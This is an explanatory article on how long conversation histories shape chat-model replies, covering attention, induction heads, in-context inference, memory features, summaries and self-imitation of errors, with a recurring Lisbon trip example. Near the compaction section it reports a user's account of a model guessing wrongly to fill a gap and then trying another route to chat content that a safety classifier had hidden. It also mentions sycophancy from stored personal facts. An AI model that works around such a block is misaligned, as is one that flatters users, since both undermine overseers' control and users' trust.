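# Effects of a long conversation history on language models: coherence, extrapolation and misapplied information

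## What a language model receives as a conversation grows

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are language models that their developers have trained further to answer messages. The model itself keeps no record of a conversation between replies. Before each reply, the software around the model resends the conversation history, meaning all the earlier user messages and model replies, together with the newest message. This history lets the model work out what "the second one" refers to, or keep to a spending limit that the user named an hour earlier. It can also lead the model to repeat a mistake from an earlier reply, or to bring up a personal detail where nobody wants it.

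### The transcript that travels with every message

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These stay the same throughout a chat, while the model's input grows with each message. A company may later train new models on its users' chats, as OpenAI may do when a user's settings allow it.

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request, including the model's latest reply and the new user message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to keep the transcript on their own servers. With message threads, a test feature that Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list under November 2026, the program sends only the new messages and the server supplies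 the rest. OpenAI offers a similar option but still bills every earlier token in the conversation as input.

Models process text in units called tokens, often words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. The developer's standing instructions, attached documents and the output of any tools count towards the limit.

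Because the whole transcript is resent each turn, the total processing grows faster than the conversation. If each turn adds 400 tokens, the transcript is 8,000 tokens long after twenty turns, but the model has processed 84,000 tokens in total. Companies reduce this processing by caching, or storing intermediate results for text that has not changed. Cached text still occupies the window, as Anthropic points out, and the reply still depends on it.

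A model doesn't always receive the full transcript, and this matters most in long chats. Some chat products drop the oldest messages when space runs out, and others replace the early part of the conversation with a summary. Older Claude models lose the reasoning they wrote before earlier answers, while newer ones keep it. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *Beyond the Final Prompt* that anyone who tests a product should handle the conversation history the same way the product does, since otherwise the test measures a different system.

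A model also has no record of who wrote each message beyond its label in the transcript, "user" or "assistant". Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. Researchers can therefore delete a model's past replies, or insert an error into one, and observe how its later replies change. Some newer systems restrict this. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error if a program edits an early message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after that message.

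### A trip to Lisbon

A constructed example helps distinguish the effects. A user asks a chat model to plan four nights in Lisbon, gives a budget of €900 for hotel and food, and mentions a nut allergy. The model suggests a hotel in Alfama at €95 a night, one in Baixa at €130 and one in Belém at €110. The user turns down the Baixa hotel because the street is noisy, and the model compares the other two at greater length. The user asks, "Which is better?" After the model answers, the user changes the subject and asks for a short poem for a colleague who retires on Friday.

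The message "Which is better?" doesn't identify the two hotels being compared. They appear only in the model's own replies, and the reason there are two rather than three appears only in an earlier user message. The budget is relevant but doesn't settle the choice, since the Alfama hotel would leave €520 for food and the Belém hotel €460. Tannenbaum gives a similar example ending in "Which one would you choose?" and describes such a message as an update to a request already set out in earlier turns.

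The allergy matters a great deal when the user asks about restaurants, but it has little to do with the hotels unless breakfast is included. The allergy, the budget and the noisy street don't belong in the poem, yet they are all still in the input when the model writes it, and nothing in the transcript marks them as no longer needed. Labelling the allergy (as "important", for example) wouldn't solve the problem, because whether a detail is relevant depends on the request.

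### From history to reply

Let u₁, u₂, … stand for the user's messages and r₁, r₂, … for the model's replies. At turn t the history is

h_t = (u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

and the reply is a sample from a probability distribution over possible replies:

r_t ~ p(reply | h_t, u_t).

The model generates its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the history, the new message and the reply so far. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends. The new message and the finished reply then join the history, so h_{t+1} consists of h_t followed by u_t and r_t.

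Chance therefore has lasting effects on a conversation. Suppose the model favours a hotel in Belém over one in Alfama by 55 to 45. One random draw decides which hotel the reply recommends, and the recommendation then becomes part of the input. If the draw had gone the other way, the restaurant suggestions would have started from a different part of the city.

In the simplest experiment on the effects of history, researchers hold u_t fixed and compare replies from p(reply | h_t, u_t) with replies from p(reply | u_t), where the model receives only the last message. They can also change one part of h_t, such as the sentence about the allergy, and leave the rest. Because replies vary by chance, a single pair proves little, so the comparison needs repeated samples or many conversations.

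### Attention and learning from context

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a design in which the model combines information from different positions in the text by means of attention. For each token i, the model computes a score s_ij against every token j up to and including i. The score is the product of two lists of numbers that the model derives from the tokens, a "query" for i and a "key" for j, scaled by the length of the lists. The model then turns the scores into weights:

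a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{l ≤ i} exp(s_il).

The weights are positive and add up to one. The model uses them to compute a weighted average of information from the tokens, and passes the result on. It does this many times in parallel in each of its many layers, with different queries and keys each time. When it processes "which is better?", some of these operations may put most of their weight on "Alfama" and "Belém".

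In this standard form no earlier token gets a weight of exactly zero, so the allergy always has some part in the computation behind the poem, though its share may be too small to matter. Because the weights add up to one, each added token reduces the share left for the others. How much weight a useful token retains depends on the gap between its score and theirs. If it scores 5 and all the others score 0, it receives about 60% of the weight among 100 others, but about 1.5% among 10,000. With a score of 12, it would still receive about 94% among 10,000, so a long history does not necessarily drown out the useful parts. Training shapes the scores, so arithmetic alone cannot show how well a given model separates what it needs from what it does not. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to influence, because later layers can amplify or cancel what an earlier one has gathered.

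In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text before it, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will supply the French for the fourth, even without being told to translate. The ability comes from training on text in which the beginning helps to predict the rest, such as a table that keeps the same columns or a story that keeps the same character names. In the Lisbon chat, the same ability lets the model keep giving prices in euros after the user has done so once. The model may also repeat a mistake that appears in several of its earlier replies, because the mistake is a pattern in the text too.

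### Three sources of accumulated text

The user's messages contain the goals, limits and corrections. They are the best evidence of what the user wants, but they go out of date, and users rarely say when a limit no longer applies.

The model's earlier replies are usually longer than the user's messages, so they often make up most of the history. The model needs some of their content for the next turn, such as the descriptions of the hotels. Other parts are guesses, errors or habits of phrasing. If the model invented a rooftop terrace for the Belém hotel, the terrace now appears in the transcript in the same form as the user's real budget.

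Facts can also come from a product's memory feature, which stores information from past conversations and inserts it into new ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. The feature began in April 2024 as a list of notes, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and a year later the company added a background process that compiles memories from the user's chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) cites an outside investigation by Johann Rehberger, who concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and placed it in the context of every new chat. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, so the details may no longer hold. Claude's memory worked differently when Willison examined it. The model called tools to search past chats, and the user could see each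 call.

In both designs, the stored fact reaches the model as text in its input, without changing the model's weights. However, how much the user can see differs. A user can scroll up and find the allergy in the Lisbon chat. If a memory feature carries it into a new chat in the autumn, the user hasn't mentioned it there, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources under a ChatGPT reply may not show everything that shaped it.

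### Misapplied information

Misapplied information is a detail from the history or from stored memory that a model uses in a reply where it is irrelevant, wrong or unwelcome. A line about almonds in the colleague's poem would be irrelevant. The €900 limit would be wrong if the model applied it to a later trip that the user's employer pays for. A true and relevant detail can still be unwelcome if the user has asked the model to stop mentioning it. With memory features, the detail can also come from another conversation. ChatGPT, for example, added an unrequested "Half Moon Bay" sign, a place name from Willison's past chats, to the background of a picture of his dog.

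*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with stored memory, divides the excessive use of personal facts into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear). Sycophancy only partly fits the definition above, because a model can flatter a user without any stored facts. It counts as misapplied information only when a fact about the user changes an answer that should not depend on it.

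Some misuse can't be detected from the reply alone. For example, the model might leave a harmless joke about the colleague's love of marzipan out of the poem because the input mentions the allergy. To find such effects, researchers have to compare replies generated with and without the detail in the input.

### Histories unlike the training data

Anthropic's *Create a Message* states that the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, so an ordinary chat has a familiar form. The chat's history may still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This term covers two different situations.

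The history may be longer than the conversations in training. This can happen even with a large context window, because the window is only the amount of text the system accepts. Companies seldom publish how long their training conversations were. A short history may also be of a kind that training did not cover. Suppose the model gives the wrong price for the Belém hotel six times, and the user corrects it each time. The exchange might fit on a page, but if the training conversations contained few assistants who failed so persistently, the model has had little training in how to continue. Extrapolation means continuing from either kind of out-of-distribution input.

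Very long conversations tend to be stranger because they have had more time to become so. Researchers therefore cannot separate the effects of length and strangeness just by letting conversations run on. They would have to add ordinary text to vary the length, or change the content while keeping the length the same.

The second sense can also lead to circular reasoning. If researchers call a history out-of-distribution only after the model has gone wrong, the term merely redescribes the failure. Novelty alone doesn't explain the failure either, because almost every conversation of more than a few turns is new word for word, and a model can handle a new conversation if the patterns it learned in training extend to it. The term explains more when researchers can say beforehand which feature of the history is rare in training, and show that the failure disappears when they remove that feature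 or train the model on more examples of it.

### Who decides that one reply is better

Researchers studying conversation history often compare hundreds or thousands of replies, more than they could afford to pay people to read. Many use an LLM judge instead, a language model that scores or compares other models' replies. The judge receives the conversation, the candidate replies and written criteria.

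Tannenbaum, who works at the company Aiso, shows the usual precautions. His judge saw the whole conversation and three answers labelled A, B and C, and he shuffled the labels from case to case so that a preference for whichever answer came first could not favour one condition. For 48 of his 180 conversations he ran the judge again with the answers in a different order, and measured how often the two verdicts matched. He reported the match as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

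κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would give. The correction can be large. If each of two judges calls 90% of cases "different" at random, they will agree 82% of the time, and kappa will be zero.

A high kappa between two runs of one judge shows that the judge is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. Tannenbaum says the second run does not replace human validation. One OpenAI model wrote the answers and another judged them, so the second run would not reveal a bias they share.

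Long histories make the problem worse, because the judge reads the same transcript as the model under test and may be affected in the same way. A judge that has just read about the nut allergy might score a poem that alludes to it as thoughtful and personal, when the user would find it odd. Whether a detail is unwelcome depends on the user. Researchers who use an LLM judge for that question need to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones, preferably from people who judge their own conversations.

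## What earlier turns add to a reply, and how much of them is needed

Besides the hotels and the budget, the history of the Lisbon chat shows that both sides write in English and that the model has used "hotel" rather than "guesthouse" throughout. Everything before the poem also makes travel the most likely subject of the next message. A reply that keeps to all this reads as part of the same conversation. Some researchers have measured the benefit by looking at how well a model predicts text as it receives more of it, and others by removing the history and comparing the replies.

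### Prediction loss by position

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The average loss at the 50th token of many documents, minus the average at the 500th, measures how much the text in between helps the model predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found a drop of about 0.4 nats, which means the model's typical probability for the right token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

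The gain per token shrinks as the text grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes the loss as falling roughly as a power law in the position, with larger models improving faster over the first few tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds a theory on a similar hypothesis about language itself, namely that the uncertainty about the next token after n earlier ones follows a curve of the form

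H_n ≈ H_∞ + A·n^(−γ),

where H_∞ is the uncertainty that no amount of earlier text removes. On such a curve, each doubling of the text removes the same fraction of what is left to gain. With γ at 0.3, for example, that fraction is 19%, and the second thousand tokens bring far less than the first.

H_n describes the best possible predictor. Extra text cannot hurt such a predictor on average, because it could always ignore the addition. Extra text can hurt a trained model, so researchers have to measure the model's loss at each position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains how to interpret the resulting curve. If the loss at the 100th token is lower than at the 90th, the ten extra tokens at the far end of the context have helped. If the two are equal, either those tokens held nothing useful or the model failed to use them. This interpretation is valid only if all positions are equally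 hard to predict, which isn't true of ordinary documents with their titles and opening paragraphs, so the paper's test data rotate each sequence by a random amount. A model may also do better than another at late positions simply because it does better everywhere. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes gains specific to late positions from gains at every position by comparing models position by position on 10,000 long web documents.

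All these curves are averages over documents rather than chats, and Olsson and colleagues' texts stopped at 512 tokens. The loss also gives every token equal weight, so "the" counts as much as a word in a hotel's name. The curves are good evidence that models use earlier text, but they don't measure whether a user gets a better answer.

### Matching the other speaker's wording

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, studied style in dialogue. They kept the first five turns of two-person conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had each of 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families write one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. They scored each reply by how similar it was to the turn just before it. For length, the score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the word counts of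 the turn and the reply, so a 14-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.83. Other measures covered shared words, shared names, and the frequency of small words such as pronouns and articles.

The researchers compared the scores with those of a random turn from the same collection and of the human reply that the model's text had replaced. In all 48 combinations of model and collection, the models shared more names with the previous turn than a random turn did. They also matched its length more closely in 81% of the combinations and shared more of its words in 85%. More surprisingly, in 79% of the combinations the models reused more of the other speaker's words than the human reply did, and in 62.5% they matched the length of the turn more closely.

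Models that had only learned to continue text copied the other speaker's style most. Models trained further to follow instructions were usually closer to the human level, or below it, although they repeated names more than people did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the copying comes from training on whole documents, most of which have one author and so one style. A model trained this way would treat the other speaker's style as the style of the document.

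Some of the matching comes from how it was measured. The largest Llama model without instruction training rarely used words like "some" and "many", whether or not the previous turn had contained any. Since only 27% of the previous turns did, its replies "matched" most of them by default. The replies were also at most 40 tokens long, and the dialogue came from film scripts rather than from people asking a chatbot for help. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) instead had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o talk to each other, and found that their sentence structures grew more alike as the conversation went on. The general tendency seems real, but neither experiment tested whether users of chat products benefit from it.

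### Induction heads

Induction heads are a known part of the mechanism behind these effects. An induction head is an attention head (one of a transformer's parallel attention operations) that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two properties, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the earlier B, and it must raise the probability of B coming next.

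This process takes two layers. Suppose the retiring colleague is called Graça Moniz, and the user has given the full name once. In the first layer, a head copies information about each token into the position of the next, so the position of "Moniz" carries the information "preceded by Graça". When "Graça" comes up again in the poem, a head in a later layer attends to that position and makes "Moniz" more likely as the next token. One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Moniz" and the second "Graça" have no information in common until the first layer has copied it. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it works for a name that never occurred in training.

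Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. They examined 34 transformers at many points in training. Induction heads appeared within a narrow window early in training, and in the same window the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Single-layer models did not show this jump unless the researchers altered the design so that one layer could take account of the previous token by itself. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models abolished almost all the in-context learning. The researchers had no such removal tests for the largest models, where their argument relies on the two changes happening together.

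*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal tests to somewhat larger models. It reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fell to chance on synthetic sequences when their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that the models rely on induction heads for those sequences, but the sequences are well suited to a copying circuit, so the result doesn't show how much of an ordinary chat reply depends on copying. The 3-billion model's remaining ability also suggests that larger models have other ways to do the task.

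Induction heads can also make prediction worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on "Potter" rose when induction heads formed, because the model now predicted another "Dursley".

### The conversation as evidence

Copying explains how a model can reuse a name, but a long history also changes what kind of text the model expects. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat this as inference about a hidden cause. They suppose that each training document has a concept θ behind it, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the next words well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far:

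p(next | text) = Σ_θ p(next | text, θ) · p(θ | text).

Each term is a prediction under one concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the text. As evidence builds up, one concept gets nearly all the weight, and the model's prediction comes to match the prediction under that concept.

In a chat, the hypothesis might be that the user is a travel agent planning for a client. The odds in favour of a hypothesis H after n turns are

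odds_n = odds_0 × Π_{i=1}^{n} [ p(turn_i | H) / p(turn_i | not H) ].

Suppose a hypothesis H starts at odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and each turn is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, so each turn doubles the odds. After three turns the odds are 8 to 99, and the probability is still about 7%. After seven turns they are 128 to 99, or 56%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. Each turn adds equally strong evidence, but the probability rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A user might therefore see the model's manner change around the seventh turn, even though that turn is no stronger evidence than the others.

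The multiplication is valid only if the turns are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether the user is a travel agent, one turn tells us nothing more about the next. Xie and colleagues make this assumption about the examples in a prompt. They draw each example separately from the same concept, as in "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". Even so, the joined text looks odd to a model trained on biographies, where an occupation rather than another person would come after "German". They prove that the model's error still becomes as small as possible, given enough examples, if each example carries enough information to outweigh the oddness:

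Σ_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side sums, over the k tokens of an example, how strongly each token favours the true concept θ* over a rival θ on average. The right side is the disturbance from starting an example afresh and from the separator between examples. The proof also requires that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that θ* is among the concepts in that distribution, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of conversation that were absent from training.

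In experiments, small models trained on synthetic text behaved largely as the theory predicts, with higher accuracy when the examples were longer or more numerous. The order of the examples also affected the results, which wouldn't happen if each example contributed an independent factor. LSTMs, an older design without the attention layers of a transformer, also learned in context, so induction heads can't be the only possible mechanism. The two accounts are compatible because induction heads are a specific circuit, while the theory describes what a good predictor should infer with whatever circuit it has.

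Treating turns as independent evidence is a poor assumption for real chats. When a user asks for a cheap hotel and then a cheap restaurant, the second request adds only a little evidence about their budget. The model's own replies are even weaker evidence, because a reply based on a guess about the user doesn't support that guess. Later models of in-context learning therefore let evidence accumulate more slowly. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) includes a term for the diminishing returns from correlated observations, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models evidence as growing as a power of the number of examples, to fit earlier experimental results.

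If the total evidence in the example above grew with the square root of the number of turns, the hypothesis would pass 50% after 44 turns instead of seven, and reach 91% after 100. Any forecast of when a conversation will change a model's expectations therefore depends heavily on that exponent.

### How much the last message leaves out

If history matters this much for prediction, the last message alone should be a poor basis for a reply. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, studied 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of chats between recruited participants and various models. The last message contained about 36% of the distinct content words that the user had written in the whole conversation. This share is low mostly because one message is short. A random sample of the user's words, as long as the last message, would have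 covered almost as much.

Tannenbaum's second measure is more useful. He searched for explicit signs of nine kinds of information, including a budget, a place, a correction and a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind appeared earlier but not in the last message. Among conversations with five or more user messages, the figures were 72.2% and 71.0%. The last message also introduced a new kind of information in nearly a fifth of conversations. But a word search can't show whether an old budget still applies, and Tannenbaum generated no new answers in that study.

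He did so a month later in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, with 90 conversations from each collection. A model answered the last message of each conversation three times: with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of the history in at most 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does. A new recommendation counted as a material difference, but a change of tone did not. After weighting by the sizes of the two collections, Tannenbaum found that 44.7% of the answers without history differed materially from those with it (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The judge rated the full-history answers at 3.80 out of 4 for satisfying the request, against 3.31 without history. The full-history answer scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%.

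With the summary, the score was 3.78, practically the same as with the full history, but 30.8% of the answers differed materially from those given with the full history. Tannenbaum concludes that a summary preserves an answer's quality better than its content.

That conclusion also depends on how often two answers from the same full history differ, which the experiment didn't measure because the model wrote only one answer per condition. A model that picks Belém 55% of the time and Alfama 45% will contradict itself in 49.5% of pairs of answers, even with identical input. Chance may therefore account for some of both the 30.8% and the 44.7%. The chance rate may be high, since removing the history changed 31.0% of answers even in conversations with few signs that the last message depended on earlier ones. Tannenbaum takes this as a warning that such messages are not safely self-contained, but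 the result would be the same if almost a third of pairs differed by chance. The difference in satisfaction is better evidence, as is the 13.9-point gap between 30.8% and 44.7%, since chance should inflate both of those rates.

The results have other limits. All the answers came from one small model, GPT-5.4 mini. The LLM judge, GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on the main comparison in 91.7% of the cases it judged twice (κ = 0.83), but no person checked the verdicts. The effect was about twice as large in the commercial conversations (68.5%), which outsiders can't obtain, as in PRISM (35.4%). Tannenbaum's papers recommend measuring whole conversations when tracking how brands appear in AI answers, and his employer, Aiso, may have an interest in that advice.

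### What happens with a shortened history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that most of the history is unnecessary. They sampled 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Three small open models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then answered each user message after the first, with the full history and, separately, with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one for quality and the better one for staying on topic.

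The table counts the models, out of four, for which a reduced history did about as well as the full one.

| What the model received besides the new message | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last exchange | 4 | 3 |
| All user messages, with no replies | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The "about as well" category is generous, since it includes cases where the full history won more often, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than ten points apart. Summaries still often did better than the full history, and they shortened the models' answers by about a quarter. In one conversation about a training method, the user asked why a certain division helps, then whether it would slow the network down when it was far from the solution. With the full history, the model wrote 11,000 characters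 that mostly answered the first question again, while with summaries it kept to the second question and wrote under 4,000.

A model can manage with little history partly because many messages don't depend on it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the messages by how much they relied on earlier turns. It classed 36.4% as new requests that a reader could understand without any history, such as a general programming question in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback ("Use Python instead of Java"), and the remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail ("Reflect on your response"). Removing the model's earlier replies made little difference for new requests. The replies helped with follow-ups, but GPT-5.2's answers without them still won roughly 30% of those comparisons.

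The replies in these histories came from the original logs, and many were written by older models. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, two of the open models did better with the replies left out, while GPT-5.2 and the smallest model still gave better answers with them included. Leaving out the replies helps partly because models carry over errors from them. In maths problems revealed over several turns, it recovered some of the lost accuracy.

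Huang and colleagues checked whether the long history had misled the judge by repeating the judging with only the user's messages in view. Under this judging, the version without replies often did about as well as the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 verdicts by hand and agreed with 74 of them on quality. This check used a small sample and a single reader, who knew what the study was about.

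Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, a system could decide each time. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability P that the judge would prefer the answer with full history. Their filter keeps the replies when

P − λ·(l / l̄) ≥ τ,

where l is the length of the earlier replies in tokens, l̄ is the average length, and λ and τ set how much the designers care about cost. With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of full history at 87% of the token cost. At settings that saved more, around 38% to 49% of the tokens for the four models, the answers were at least as good as with full history in 87.5% to 92.7% of turns.

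The classifier was weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1 (F1 combines how many of the right cases it finds with how many of its picks are right). No single feature of the message or history reliably predicted the judge's choice. The filter probably does well mainly because so many turns never needed the earlier replies, so it has few chances to make a serious mistake. Nobody can yet reliably identify in advance the turns that do need them.

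### Reconciling the two results

In the tests that both studies ran, answers got worse with no history, but average quality held up with a summary. This was true even though Tannenbaum condensed everything into one short paragraph, while Huang and colleagues kept each user message word for word.

The two studies counted different things. Huang and colleagues asked which answer was better, while Tannenbaum also asked whether the answers differed materially. If a summary leads the model to recommend Alfama instead of Belém, and both hotels suit the user, the result is a tie in the first study and a material difference in the second. The figures of 36.4% for self-contained messages and 44.7% for changed answers are also compatible. The 55.3% of answers that did not change could include replies to all the self-contained messages and to others whose missing context the model could guess or ask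 about.

How much of the history a designer should keep therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants good answers at low cost can usually drop the full text of old replies, as long as the user's messages and the latest exchange remain. Someone testing which product a chatbot recommends, or who needs a plan to stay the same from day to day, has more reason to keep everything. Neither study covers the longest chats. Tannenbaum excluded histories over about 12,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues stopped at ten exchanges.

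### Automatic summaries in products

When a chat becomes too long to keep in full, a product may replace the early messages with a summary, which developers call compaction. Programming assistants such as Claude Code and Codex use similar methods, and some also discard old tool output.

A summary keeps explicit facts best, such as the budget, the allergy and the rejected hotel. According to Tannenbaum, it may lose the order in which the user considered and rejected options, along with hesitation and open questions. It may also turn a suggestion from the model into an apparent decision, so that "the model proposed Belém" becomes "the user is staying in Belém". But a summary can also remove outdated or distracting material, which may be why the shortened version sometimes did better. His experiment measured only the overall effect, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

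The summary also has to be written before the questions it will help answer are asked. Tannenbaum reproduced this condition by hiding the last message from the model that wrote the summaries. A chat product has the same constraint, but it has far more text to condense and may have to do so repeatedly. If each summary is based on the previous one and keeps 95% of its details, about 74% of the original details remain after six rounds.

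In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, EshAlora (2026) describes a thriller they had been playing out with Claude models since August, in a single chat of over six thousand messages that the app had compacted at least six times. After a compaction in late September, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the current scene but was missing events from a few scenes earlier, and it filled one gap with a wrong guess. EshAlora had to retell the important events.

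As a safeguard against this, the product had added a system note after earlier compactions saying that the model could open a file containing the full conversation. This time the file went back only to the compaction. When the model tried to read the chat by another route, it reportedly got a message that a safety classifier had flagged the chat and that the content was hidden. EshAlora knew of the message only from what the models reported, and couldn't establish whether the flag or a recent redesign of the app had cut the file short. One user's account of an unusual chat can't establish how often compaction fails, but it does show why access to the original text matters. A model with a working transcript can look up a detail that the summary left out, provided it recognises the gap instead of guessing.

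## How models come to imitate their own earlier replies

Self-imitation is a model's tendency to repeat the content or form of its earlier replies, including their errors. Some papers call this conversational inertia or contextual inertia. Much of it is harmless, since a user wants a hotel in Belém to keep the same name and price throughout the conversation. It becomes context pollution when errors, inventions or stylistic habits spread from earlier replies into later ones.

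### How one reply shapes the next

Suppose the model opens its first reply in the Lisbon chat by complimenting the user's taste and ends it with three tips, though the request called for neither. That reply is now the only example in the history of how this assistant answers. According to both the induction-head and Bayesian accounts, it makes a second reply with the same structure more likely. Each further reply of this kind adds another example to the history and makes a plain answer less likely.

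The model produces each reply by ordinary prediction from the text so far, so the habit can grow from a single chance output. An invented fact can spread in the same way. If two replies have mentioned a rooftop terrace that the Belém hotel doesn't have, a third reply suggesting drinks there fits the text well. If the user objects, the earlier replies stay in the transcript, which then contains several replies that mention the terrace and one message disputing it.

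### Mistaking a guess for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why a model that conditions on its own output reasons badly, even if it has learned its training data perfectly. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of choices made by an expert who knows where the prize is, so in those records the opened box always holds the prize.

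Now the model has to choose without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, as it should. But its own choice now appears in the sequence where the expert's choice used to be, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the right probability is still one half.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. If somebody who knew θ chose the action, the correct inference is

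p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a).

If the model chose the action itself without knowing θ, which the notation do(a) marks, it is

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a).

The factor p(a | θ) is gone because acting on a guess about the hidden fact gives the model no evidence for that fact. The model can still learn from the results of its actions.

In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model tries machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine. But a model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six (60% against 10%). Together the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine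 3 after losing on it.

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the model chose the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs of this kind. In all three runs without the faulty factor, the model had moved to the best machine by the end.

In a chat, θ might be what the user wants. If the user has stated it clearly, Ortega and colleagues expect a wrong guess by the model to have a negligible effect. A wrong guess matters more when the user's messages are vague. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an invented restaurant chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the user asks again.

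The paper has no experiments with language models, and its argument applies to a model that treats all text alike. Chat transcripts label each message, so a model could learn to discount the ones marked "assistant". Ortega and colleagues describe training that would teach this, in which the model acts first and then learns what an expert would have done in the same position. Other researchers have put errors into the history to find out how far actual chat models discount their own replies.

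### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried were close to perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

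Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The longer input might have been harder to use, or the model's mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

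Even when all the earlier answers in the history were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. When the researchers raised the share of wrong answers but kept the length the same, accuracy fell further. This is good evidence that the errors themselves lowered accuracy.

Larger models handled long histories better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too lost accuracy as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

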